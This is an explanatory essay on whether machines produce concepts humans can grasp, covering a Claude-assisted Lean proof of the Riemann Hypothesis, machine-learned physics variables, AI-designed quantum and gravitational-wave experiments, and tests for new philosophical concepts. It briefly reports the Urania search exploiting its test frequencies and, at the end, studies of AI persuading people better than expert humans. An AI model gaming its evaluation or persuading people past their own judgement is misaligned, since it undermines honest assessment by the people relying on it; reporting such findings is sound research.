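Many reports also give the length as more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge mentioned this figure in his note when he explained why he was publishing only Lean code. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he said on 23 November that he had been joking and apologised for the confusion. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still treats the document as real. The figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how much a person would have to read.

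People can write very long proofs too. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without AI. Masullo had worked on it for 12 years, according to Geekweek, and the manuscript has about 940 pages. Masullo says it is far from ready, and ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný* reports that experts are fairly sceptical. Even if the draft is wrong, nobody would explain its length by saying that Masullo has concepts other people cannot acquire.

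### Explaining the proof to people

Rubinstein began writing an exposition almost immediately, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. His second draft, dated 22 November, had 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Other people soon produced longer accounts. Root.cz describes one of 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and one of 1,155 pages by Bartosz Naskręcki. Both relied heavily on AI, and nobody had independently reviewed either in full.

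About two weeks after the announcement, Siniša Slijepčević's group in Zagreb presented another account of the whole proof, made with their own AI system, Aleph. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Slijepčević says that theirs seems to have been the first such account and that it puts the argument in a much clearer logical order.

The shortest account is "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans", a six-page note that the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz published on 2 December. MeteoWeb explains its main result, which Holtz calls the fourth-power criterion. She starts with a sum that uses von Mangoldt's weights to record the contribution of certain inert primes. She samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, and multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³ to make up for the growing gaps between samples. From 10⁴ to 11⁴, for example, the gap is 4,641 and the factor is 4 × 10³,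 or 4,000. The samples therefore give a rough average over all numbers.

Holtz proves that the Riemann Hypothesis is true if, for every ε > 0, the total of these samples grows no faster than T^(2+ε), where T is the number of samples. The largest sample is at T⁴, whose square root is T², so this is again an error of about square-root size.

A zero off the critical line would add a wave that grows faster than the criterion allows. The wave would have peaks as well as troughs, and its peaks would eventually exceed the upper limit, so Holtz needs no lower limit. This part of the argument uses only results that mathematicians knew before 20 November.

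But Holtz does not prove that the total stays below the limit. Readers still have to rely on the Lean proof for that step, which uses the chain of theta lifts. Mathematicians already knew many other statements that would imply the Riemann Hypothesis, and the difficulty had always been proving one. Holtz's note makes it much easier to see what the machine proof had to achieve, but it leaves out the part most likely to contain a new concept.

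Holtz wrote the note with help from ChatGPT, so these dates are better evidence of how quickly people and AI systems together can produce an explanation than of how quickly anyone understood one. A mathematician who publishes 1,000 pages that a model wrote may have followed only some of them. According to Geekweek, mathematicians estimated that it could take years for people to understand the Lean code, but they made that estimate before the shorter versions appeared.

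### New mathematics or a new connection

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that people prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or that someone has to connect two previously unconnected areas. According to Zador, Tao said on another podcast in October that AI still could not make headway on the hypothesis, and predicted that people and AI together would make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced his proof five weeks later.

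Tao was wrong about the date, but his description from March may still be right. Stepanov's argument belongs to the study of polynomials over finite fields and theta lifts to the theory of automorphic forms, so using a chain of lifts in place of multiplicity looks like the kind of connection Tao had in mind. Before anyone had verified the proof, the number theorist Hector Pasten made a similar point in International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. He said a correct proof that people understood would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

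Zador tried to measure how widely the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis ranges across fields. With Claude's help, he grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to those fields. He then calculated each proof's effective number of fields, which is 1 if every step lies in one field and 12 if the steps are spread evenly over twelve. The Riemann Hypothesis proof scored 12, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields. Both figures were higher than those for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and three proofs by people, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

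Zador points out that he is not a mathematician and that software did all the sorting, mostly from the names of files and results. Another problem with the comparison is that much of Alpöge's original code built established theory that Mathlib lacked. If Mathlib had contained this theory, many of those steps would probably not have appeared in the proof's own files, and the proof's score might have been lower. The count also does not distinguish new connections from old ones, such as the link between elliptic curves and theta functions, which goes back to the nineteenth century.

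Zador thinks the proof resembles Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which came from searching further than any person could. He also says that, as far as mathematicians can tell so far, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. That may be true, but the process Alpöge describes does not sound much like an undirected search. Alpöge and Claude were looking for something that would behave like multiplicity, and they used this to decide which constructions to try. On Asvin G.'s broad definition, a concept is anything that reshapes a search, so they were using one even before they knew how to make it work.

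An essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website claimed in August that AI had built no new conceptual framework in mathematics. The two-thirds theorem from that month fits this claim well, since Ye and others could reach similar results with old tools. The November proof is harder to judge. Its chain of theta lifts is much less than a new framework like calculus or group theory, but a smaller concept can still be new, as Euler's count of the bridges at a landmass was.

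Alpöge's difficulties are weak evidence that anything in the argument is beyond human reach. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, and that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. But he also said he knew little about some of the automorphic forms involved, which other people have spent their careers studying.

James Maynard, a number theorist and Fields medallist, said that no human yet fully understood the proof and that it was "slightly unsatisfying" for it to come from AI, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compared the proof in Geekweek to a crashed spaceship that people can now examine. So far, people have mostly found ideas that number theorists teach their students: theta functions, elliptic curves and the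 conflict between divisibility and size. They could still find an unfamiliar idea in the parts nobody has explained, particularly the proof that so many lifts work together.

If people could use a concept from the proof on other problems, that would be good evidence that they had acquired it. On 29 November Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. Someone checked the code a day later and found that it compiled but assumed three outside theorems without proving them. Nobody had yet confirmed that Axiom Math had stated those theorems correctly.

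## Can physicists interpret what machines find?

Lean checked every step of the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and accepted it before anyone could explain it. Physics has no such checker. Physicists test a theory by comparing its predictions with experiments, and a prediction can be right even if nobody understands the quantities behind it. If a neural network predicts a system perfectly from numbers that nobody can interpret, physicists still have to work out whether those numbers express a new concept or only a mixture of familiar ones.

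### Different variables, same predictions

Two numbers determine how a frictionless pendulum will move: its angle from the vertical, θ, and its angular velocity, ω. In suitable units of time, they obey

dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −sin θ.

Suppose a network stores u = θ + ω and v = θ + 2ω instead. It has lost nothing, because ω = v − u and θ = 2u − v. The equations become

du/dt = (v − u) − sin(2u − v) and dv/dt = (v − u) − 2 sin(2u − v),

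and they predict exactly the same motion. But u is as hard to interpret as a direction in a network that mixes a text's language with its type.

The same thing can happen with any system. If variables z predict an observation x by a rule x = f(z), and h is any invertible function, then the variables w = h(z) predict x equally well, because x = f(h⁻¹(w)). The function h can be far more complicated than the two sums above. We therefore can't determine from prediction alone which variables to treat as concepts, a difficulty called the identification problem.

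Physicists choose between equivalent variables on other grounds. For example, the pendulum's energy is ½ω² + (1 − cos θ), with one term for motion and one for height. In the scrambled variables it is ½(v − u)² + 1 − cos(2u − v), which is still constant, but its two meaningful parts are hard to notice. People can also use angles and velocities to describe a door or a planet, whereas they have no other use for θ + 2ω.

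### A network that put the Sun at the centre

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) tried to make a network choose good variables by restricting what it could do with them. Their system, SciNet, has an encoder that compresses observations into a few numbers and a decoder that uses only those numbers to answer a question, such as where a particle will be at a later time. For a damped pendulum, SciNet stored the frequency and the damping separately and left its spare numbers unused. Its errors dropped once it had two numbers for a single quantum bit and six for a pair, as expected from quantum theory.

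In the best-known experiment, SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth. The data were 3,665 weekly observations, simulated for dates within Copernicus's lifetime, with the planets moving in perfect circles. SciNet had to turn the first pair of angles into two numbers, add a fixed amount to each number every week, and use the updated numbers to predict the later angles. The numbers it learned were combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun.

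The rule about adding a fixed amount explains most of this result. As seen from the Sun, Earth moves about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7. As seen from Earth, Mars speeds up, slows down and sometimes goes backwards, so no fixed weekly amount would work. But the sum of the two Sun-centred angles also grows steadily, by 10.6 degrees a week, and so does their difference, by 3.2. SciNet could have satisfied the rule equally well with such combinations as with the angles themselves, so the rule narrowed the identification problem but did not solve it.

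One of the two angles was also almost given in the data, because the Sun's direction from Earth is opposite to Earth's direction from the Sun. The researchers also chose a rule that suited the answer, namely that the hidden quantities must change uniformly over time. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), which repeats the experiment, states this condition openly. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues have a similar worry about rediscoveries in general, that people who build such a system know what they hope to find and may build it in without noticing. Iten and colleagues say that the method might produce entirely new representations of more complicated systems, but that it remains hard for people to learn physics from them.

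### Counting the variables in a video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, gave their system less help. They filmed or simulated nine systems, including pendulums, a lava lamp and a flame, and trained a network to predict the next two frames of video from the last two. It needed two frames because one frame shows where a pendulum is but not how fast it is moving. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, which the network compressed into a much shorter list.

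To estimate how many variables a system really has, the researchers looked at how these lists were spread out. If points lie along a curve, doubling the radius around one of them roughly doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a surface it multiplies the number by four, and in d dimensions by 2ᵈ. A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from another, has four variables (two angles and two angular velocities), so the number should rise sixteenfold. The method correctly gave four variables for this pendulum and six for an elastic version, which can stretch as well as swing.

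But Chen and colleagues had rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, because positions and velocities come in pairs. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) reports that their method's unrounded estimates were 3.52 for the double pendulum and 4.46 for the elastic one, and 4.46 would round to four. A newer method in the same paper gave 4.02 and 6.00. Rounding to an even number relies on what physicists already know about mechanics, and nobody knows the right number for a flame.

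The researchers then trained another network to compress each list into exactly the estimated number of variables. Nobody could read these directly as angles and velocities. To find out what they contained, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to recover those quantities from them, using correct values for 30% of the data. For the single pendulum, its errors were about 6 degrees for the angle and 43 degrees per second for the angular velocity. For the double pendulum, they were about 10 degrees for each angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the two velocities. So the variables contained much of the familiar information, but extracting it required a network trained on human variables. For the flame and the lava lamp, the researchers had no human variables to train one on. They left it to future work to turn the machine's variables into physics that people can interpret.

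They expected the variables not to be unique, and noted that one could also describe a pendulum by its kinetic and potential energies. One would have to add which side it is on and which way it is moving, since the energies don't determine either. The difficulty of reading the machine's variables is therefore weak evidence that they are new. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found that such variables are highly disorganised when nothing restricts them, and that requiring them to change smoothly made them much easier to analyse, so some of what looked alien probably came from an unfortunate choice of h.

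### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also predict well without having any general concept of what it is predicting. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary orbits (20 billion tokens). The network had 109 million parameters and predicted positions in solar systems it had never seen with an r² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

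The simulations followed Newton's law of gravitation,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the Sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the model had learned anything like this law. They reasoned that a physicist who understands gravity needs only a few examples to work out the other forces, so they trained the model a little further to predict forces and looked at how it generalised. It did badly on our own solar system after seeing 1% of the true forces.

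They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). Three of the five didn't include distance at all, although doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter.

As a control, the researchers trained a system on the true masses, positions and velocities, and it recovered Newton's law every time. This comparison is a little unfair, because a planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the transformer had little chance to learn the masses from orbits. But the transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so it should have been able to learn that distance matters.

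Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it had many rules of thumb for particular tasks. They found something similar with the board game Othello, where a model trained on lists of moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly but still got the legal next moves right. It had apparently kept little more information than it needed to continue the list.

Rules of thumb that fail on new cases are not concepts, so people who can't interpret a successful model may not be missing a concept. Other networks have done better with more help. According to Krenn and colleagues, one worked out Newton's law and the masses of planets and moons from 30 years of real observations of them, but its designers had to assume several symmetries and other physical laws. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why the transformer failed, which had remained unclear.

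### Quantum experiments that surprised their designers

A machine's ideas are easier to study when it designs experiments. Physicists can look at each laser and mirror, remove some of them in a simulation, and build the result. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn began developing Melvin, a program that designs quantum experiments. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) explains that Melvin searches for arrangements of optical parts that produce a chosen quantum state, and adds useful groups of parts to its toolbox. It found the first way to produce a certain kind of entanglement among several particles with more than two possible values each. The paper calls Melvin's techniques "highly unfamiliar, but perfectly conceivable".

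One of Melvin's later designs entangled photons in more dimensions than Krenn had thought possible. The dimension is roughly the number of different values that the entangled photons can share, and Krenn expected a maximum of 3 × 3 = 9. In *AI Finds A Way*, he says he needed a few days and a lot of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to understand what had happened. He had assumed that each source would produce one pair of photons. In Melvin's design, it is undetermined which source produced the photons, and they appear to travel through the source that was not used. Melvin had rediscovered a technique from a famous 1991 experiment by Leonard Mandel's group.

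The explanation also led Krenn to a new way of thinking about such experiments. We can draw a dot for each path a photon may take, and a line between two dots for each source that can send a pair of photons along those paths. Suppose there are four paths, a, b, c and d, and we want one photon in each. The sources ab and cd can do this together, and so can ac and bd. If no measurement can tell these two possibilities apart, the photons are in a combination of both. Adding the sources ad and bc gives a third possibility. A physicist can count such sets of lines on paper without simulating the experiment.

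Krenn's group built this idea into a second program, Theseus, which represents experiments as graphs and removes all unnecessary lines. According to Live Science's *AI designs quantum physics experiments beyond what any human has conceived*, the group took days or weeks to understand Melvin's designs but could understand Theseus's almost immediately. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, give the example of a design for entangling quantum bits, which the group at once extended to particles with more than two possible values. So the time people need depends heavily on how a machine presents its answer. The type of search also matters. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) notes that people can often interpret the results of a search over separate optical parts, while methods that adjust continuous settings lack this advantage.

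Krenn and Champion also claim that if a machine answers a question that people can't, its solution must contain new ideas for people to learn. That doesn't follow, because the machine may just have tried more combinations of old ideas. The central idea in Melvin's most surprising design was more than 20 years old.

Even so, experts can fail to recognise a known idea in a new setting. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* describes how Krenn's student Sören Arlt used a later program, PyTheus, to find a way of entangling two photons that had never interacted. Zeilinger and his colleagues had proposed such an experiment in 1993, but the program's design looked nothing like theirs, and Krenn was convinced that it was wrong. The new design was simpler than the original and used ideas from research on multi-photon interference. A mathematical analysis confirmed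 that it should work, and in December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University built it and found that it did.

### Designs for gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space, and the LIGO observatories in the United States detect them by using laser light to compare the lengths of two four-kilometre arms. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program called Urania to search for better designs. Urania starts from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters and adjusts their settings. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so changing the settings can turn one design into a completely different one. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that a five-by-five grid has about 10³⁰ possible configurations, and that people have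 explored about ten fundamentally different designs in 60 years.

After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found more than 50 designs that beat Voyager, a planned successor to the present detectors, even after the researchers optimised Voyager's settings for the same task. The best design for studying the aftermath of collisions between neutron stars was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager. It could therefore detect the same signals from 4.1 times as far away, which corresponds to about 69 times the volume of space.

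These gains come from simulations, which a search program can exploit. The researchers measured sensitivity at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, Urania produced useless designs that worked extremely well at exactly the frequencies being tested. They also acknowledge the need for much more study of how to control the detectors and how well the detectors tolerate noise and lost light.

At first nobody could understand Urania's designs. Rana Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that they looked like "alien things or AI things" and had no symmetry or beauty. Much of their complexity was unnecessary. To simplify them, the researchers set each mirror to be fully transparent or as reflective as possible, and kept the change if it made little difference. This usually removed most of the lasers. The simplified designs were still puzzling, and according to Quanta it took months to understand one that had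 an extra three-kilometre ring for the light. Adhikari's team concluded that it probably used principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

The idea is fairly simple in outline. Light pushes on mirrors, so a random change a in its brightness moves them slightly and disturbs the measurement. If s is the signal and p is the remaining noise, the detector measures

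s + p − Ka,

where K is the strength of the disturbance. But the light leaving the detector also carries a record of a. If the detector adds K times that record, it is left with s + p, and the disturbance has gone. The difficulty is that K depends on the frequency of the wave, so a long cavity has to adjust the mixture for each frequency. The design that Krenn and colleagues recommend for general use has a three-kilometre cavity and works in much this way.

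Their design for observing supernovae comes closer to a new idea. Its mirrors weigh only ten grams, so light pushes them easily. The pressure of the light acts like a spring and amplifies the signal about a thousandfold, while the noise grows only slightly. Krenn and colleagues describe this as a new generalisation of the optical springs physicists already knew about.

The design for neutron stars was the least intuitive of the three the researchers explained in detail. To make it simple enough to understand, they accepted a version with half the original's sensitivity. If people can understand only a simplified version, some of the machine's advantage may depend on details they have not understood.

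The paper does not explain most of the other designs. The researchers published the whole collection hoping that others would find techniques in it that experts don't yet know. The missing explanations don't imply that the remaining designs involve closed concepts, or even ones that are hard to acquire, since months of work were enough to understand a design that had first looked ridiculous to Adhikari.

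### Instruments, inspiration and understanding

Krenn thinks the point of such work is to help people understand physics. In the 2022 paper, he and his co-authors use an account of understanding by the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. On this account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, meaning one whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculation. Someone who understands the pendulum, for instance, knows without solving any equation that a longer one swings more slowly. An oracle that answered every question in physics correctly would not give people this ability.

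Krenn and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a machine could contribute:

- As an instrument, it shows people what they cannot observe. Simulations of the virus that causes COVID-19, for example, revealed new functions of the sugars on its spike protein.
- As a source of inspiration, it produces something surprising that people then explain. Melvin's design is one example. In another, a computer search for the structure of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where researchers had expected NH₃, and chemists explained this by a familiar process in which molecules exchange charged particles.
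- As an agent of understanding, it would do the explaining itself. In 2022 the paper's authors knew of no system that had.

They propose a test for the last of these. A human or machine teacher explains a theory and its consequences to a human student. A referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't tell them apart by the quality of their explanations in various contexts, the teacher has understood the theory. Since the student must deal with new contexts, this is close to a transfer test.

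Passing the test is good evidence that a machine understands, but failure is harder to interpret. Krenn and colleagues first call the ability to teach a person a *sufficient* condition for understanding. They then say that a machine that truly understands something will be able to explain it, and that this should always be possible, however far the subject is beyond what experts know. This assumes that no concepts are closed to human minds, which McGinn denies. A machine that had a concept humans could not acquire would fail the test because of the student's limits.

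Krenn and Champion point out that the test takes too much human effort to use on a large scale. They also find de Regt's criterion hard to apply directly to a machine because it includes the phrase "without performing exact calculations". Everything a computer does is a calculation, so someone would have to decide which calculations count as working out the answer in full.

### New concepts in physics

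Physicists have adopted ideas with the help of machines. Krenn's group still uses graphs to design most of its quantum experiments, and would probably not have started without Melvin's surprising result. But people, not Melvin, introduced the graphs when they tried to explain what it had found.

Machines have also produced formulas that physicists can use but not fully explain. In July 2025, Quanta Magazine reported that a model had found a formula for the density of clumps of dark matter, the universe's unseen matter, that fitted the data better than one made by people. Kyle Cranmer, one of the physicists involved, said the formula lacked "the story about how you get there". Anyone can read the formula's symbols, so it is less alien than a network's activations. But a formula can fit data well without introducing a new quantity that physicists can use in other problems, as they use energy.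 In the same article, the physicist Aephraim Steinberg said that AI had yet to invent new concepts, though he thought this might be about to change in physics.

In June 2026, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) similarly wrote in *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* that the deepest advances often require radically new concepts, which no AI system had yet been able to invent. They credited AI with helping people find hidden patterns and exact formulas in theoretical physics. They published this before the year's largest machine proofs, but even OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result concerns equations that physicists already had.

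Their standard is also high. One of their examples of an important idea is the path integral, Richard Feynman's way of describing a quantum system by combining all the ways in which something could happen. Physicists have used it widely, although nobody has fully defined it in strict mathematical terms. A machine could contribute something much smaller, such as the new kind of optical spring, and still give physicists a concept they lacked.

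## How would anyone recognise a new philosophical concept?

Physicists can build a strange design that a machine proposes and see whether it works, and Lean can check a strange proof. Most philosophical disputes have no such test. Suppose a teletransporter scans and destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy on Mars. Philosophers disagree about whether the person survives. Building the device wouldn't settle the question, because both sides expect the copy to step out and say that the journey went well. If a machine proposed a new concept of survival, people would need some other way to judge it.

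### How people learned to use "rigid designator"

In January 1970 the philosopher Saul Kripke gave three lectures at Princeton University, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. In them, he introduced the term *rigid designator* for an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation where that thing exists.

Teachers usually explain rigid designation through cases. "Richard Nixon" and "the winner of the 1968 US presidential election" refer to the same man, but Nixon might have lost. When we describe a situation in which Hubert Humphrey won, "the winner" refers to Humphrey, while "Nixon" still refers to Nixon. This is why the name is called rigid and the description isn't. Students often object that Nixon's parents could have called him something else. That is true, but students who say so are still using "Nixon" to refer to the same man.

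New cases show whether a student has the concept. "The number of planets" is not rigid, because it refers to eight but could have referred to seven. "The smallest prime" is also a description, but it is rigid, because 2 is the smallest prime in every possible situation. A student who has only memorised that names are rigid and descriptions are not will wrongly classify "the smallest prime" as non-rigid. Similarly, according to a comment below *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), memorising the philosophers Deleuze and Guattari's definition of "rhizome" does little to help anyone apply the term.

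A student should also be able to draw consequences from the concept. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, both of which are the planet Venus. If both names are rigid, each refers to Venus in every situation where Venus exists, so Hesperus could not exist without being Phosphorus. The identity is therefore necessary, although astronomers had to discover it by observation. Many philosophers had assumed that people could know necessary truths without observing anything.

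Even in this case, people disagree about how much was new. In 1947 the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus proved a version of the result about identity, and in the 1990s philosophers argued over whether she had anticipated Kripke's main ideas.

### A concept can be learnable and useless

People could run a transfer test on a machine's philosophical concept, much as they did with chess, by checking whether learners classify new cases as the machine does. Success would show that the learners had learned the machine's way of sorting cases, but not that it was worth learning.

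The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the concept *grue*, which illustrates the difference. In one version, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before the year 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Anyone can learn to apply this definition without mistakes. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But someone who concludes that all emeralds are grue must expect any that nobody examines before 2100 to be blue.

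People who dig up an emerald in 2100 can find out which prediction was right, but no comparable observation will show whether a concept of survival groups teletransporter cases correctly.

### Chalmers on arguments that people can reject

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015) that philosophers have converged much less on answers to their big questions than mathematicians and natural scientists have on theirs. In 2009 he and David Bourget surveyed philosophers at 99 leading departments, and about 47% of roughly 2,000 replied. On 23 of the 30 questions, no view had 60% support. Asked whether a person would survive teletransportation, 36% chose survival and 31% death. By contrast, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of the 23 problems that David Hilbert set in 1900, and partly solved seven more. Chalmers finds no universal agreement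 on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*.

A single survey can't measure convergence over time, and Chalmers says he would ideally have similar surveys from 1809 and 1909. Daniel Stoljar is more hopeful. According to the abstract of *Is There Progress in Philosophy?*, he holds that there is progress on all or reasonably many of the big questions. The same abstract includes the objection that some controversies about the mind have hardly changed since the seventeenth century.

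Chalmers's main explanation is that philosophical arguments nearly always have premises that opponents can reject without giving up much. A good example is the argument from zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to people but have no conscious experience.

- We can coherently conceive of zombies.
- Whatever we can coherently conceive of is possible.
- If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical.

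In the survey, 16% of respondents called zombies inconceivable, rejecting the first premise. Another 36% called them conceivable but not possible, rejecting the second, and 23% called them possible. Critics of the second premise often use Kripke's work. It seems conceivable that water is not H₂O, but this is impossible if both terms are rigid. Kripke also used rigid designation to argue against a physical account of pain. The concept therefore helped both sides state their case better but did not settle the dispute. Chalmers says that philosophical arguments typically lead to "sophisticated disagreement".

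Philosophers can take up a concept without accepting its inventor's conclusions. They took up Kripke's concept but disagreed about his view of names. In the survey, 34% favoured a view close to his, 29% favoured the main alternative, and 37% gave some other answer.

Chalmers also considers deeper explanations, including disputes that are really about words, questions without objective answers, and McGinn's conjecture that human minds are unsuited to philosophy. He thinks they may all be partly right but don't yet explain what is distinctive about philosophical questions. Peter van Inwagen thinks it unlikely that humans have just enough intelligence to answer them. Chalmers replies that humans seem to have just enough for science and mathematics, and leaves open whether philosophy is similar.

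### Wei Dai on philosophical competence

If philosophers don't agree on the answers to philosophical questions, developers can't train a machine to do philosophy simply by rewarding correct answers. They could try to reward good philosophical reasoning instead, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, doubts that people understand such reasoning well enough. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he says that a proof can settle a mathematical debate, but perhaps no fixed number of rounds of argument would settle every philosophical debate.

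He compares philosophy to a machine that may revise its answer. Suppose a computer is used to find out whether a certain program ever stops. It displays "no", runs the program, and changes the answer to "yes" if the program stops. The computer will eventually settle on the right answer, but someone who sees "no" can't tell whether that answer is final.

Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three activities: proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how we do both. He thinks machine learning might imitate the evaluation. But it has few examples from which to learn how people propose ideas, and the gradual changes happen in people's heads, where nobody can record them.

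Acquiring a concept is this kind of change. A system trained in 1969 to judge arguments as philosophers did then might well have marked down Kripke's argument about Hesperus, because the idea of a necessary truth discovered by observation would have looked like a mistake.

This would be less of a problem if the philosopher Timothy Williamson were right. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* describes his view that philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If so, AI systems that can do science and mathematics should be able to do philosophy too. The post considers Dai's view more likely. A reply points out that logic and set theory give people an imperfect formal account of mathematics, while philosophy has nothing like them.

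Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more optimistic, partly because humans presumably know some philosophical truths, and machines could plausibly mimic whatever lets humans know them. This is a reasonable argument about ability, but it helps less with recognising a new concept, because whoever judged the machine's work would still have to decide which departures from human philosophy were improvements. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), Carlsmith expects AI systems to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them.

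There may also be no correct way to do philosophy. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) raises this possibility, and Dai accepts that it could be true. In that case, a test could show at most that people who understood a concept wanted to use it.

### Four possible tests

**Agreement among experts.** Philosophers could study a machine's concept and vote on it, but their votes would depend partly on fashion. W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between sentences true by meaning, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and sentences true because of how the world is. The distinction was unpopular for decades, which Chalmers thinks was partly due to Quine's powerful position and his influence on graduate students. By 2009, 65% of the philosophers in the survey accepted it. A better test would be whether people who reject a concept's original purpose still use it to state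 their own views, as Kripke's opponents do. But this test takes years and favours concepts that fit existing debates.

**Dissolving an old puzzle.** William James described a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and asked whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does in the sense of passing to its north, east, south and west, but not in the sense of passing its front, side and back. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. A concept that did this for free will would be impressive, but it might only change the subject. For example, defining a free choice as one that follows from the chooser's own desires removes the conflict with the laws of nature, but it doesn't tell people whether they could have chosen differently. Chalmers thinks verbal disputes are common in philosophy, but says a real disagreement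 often remains after people clarify their words.

**Usefulness in another field.** If linguists or programmers solved problems with a machine's concept, their success would be evidence for the concept that didn't depend on philosophers' opinions. The commenter who doubted that metaphilosophy has a correct answer also thinks that "good philosophy should make you stronger", and that people who try to build things become less confused. Dai asked for examples of philosophical questions that anyone had settled this way. Another difficulty is that successful ideas tend to leave philosophy. Physics, psychology, linguistics and economics all grew out of it, and Chalmers notes that the new fields often leave the original big questions unanswered. For example, psychologists have useful concepts of memory and attention but have not explained how the mind is related to the body. For much of ethics, it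 is hard to say which other field could provide the test.

**Convergence of independently trained systems.** In the comments on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, one reader suggests building ever better models of philosophy and checking whether they still agree with one another and with careful human reasoning. Dai replies that the models could all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test.

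Models might also agree because they were trained on the same books. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes every contemporary language model as containing a facsimile of the world's philosophical literature. Suppose that one proposed concept in five is good, and that a model approves 80% of good ones and 30% of bad ones. If five models judge independently and all approve, the chance that the concept is good rises from 20% to about 97%. If their shared training makes all five always give the same verdict, their approval raises it only to 40%, the same as one model's approval would.

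### Why being convinced is poor evidence

All these tests except usefulness elsewhere depend heavily on whether someone finds a concept convincing, and machines have become very good at convincing people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

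| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. This did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

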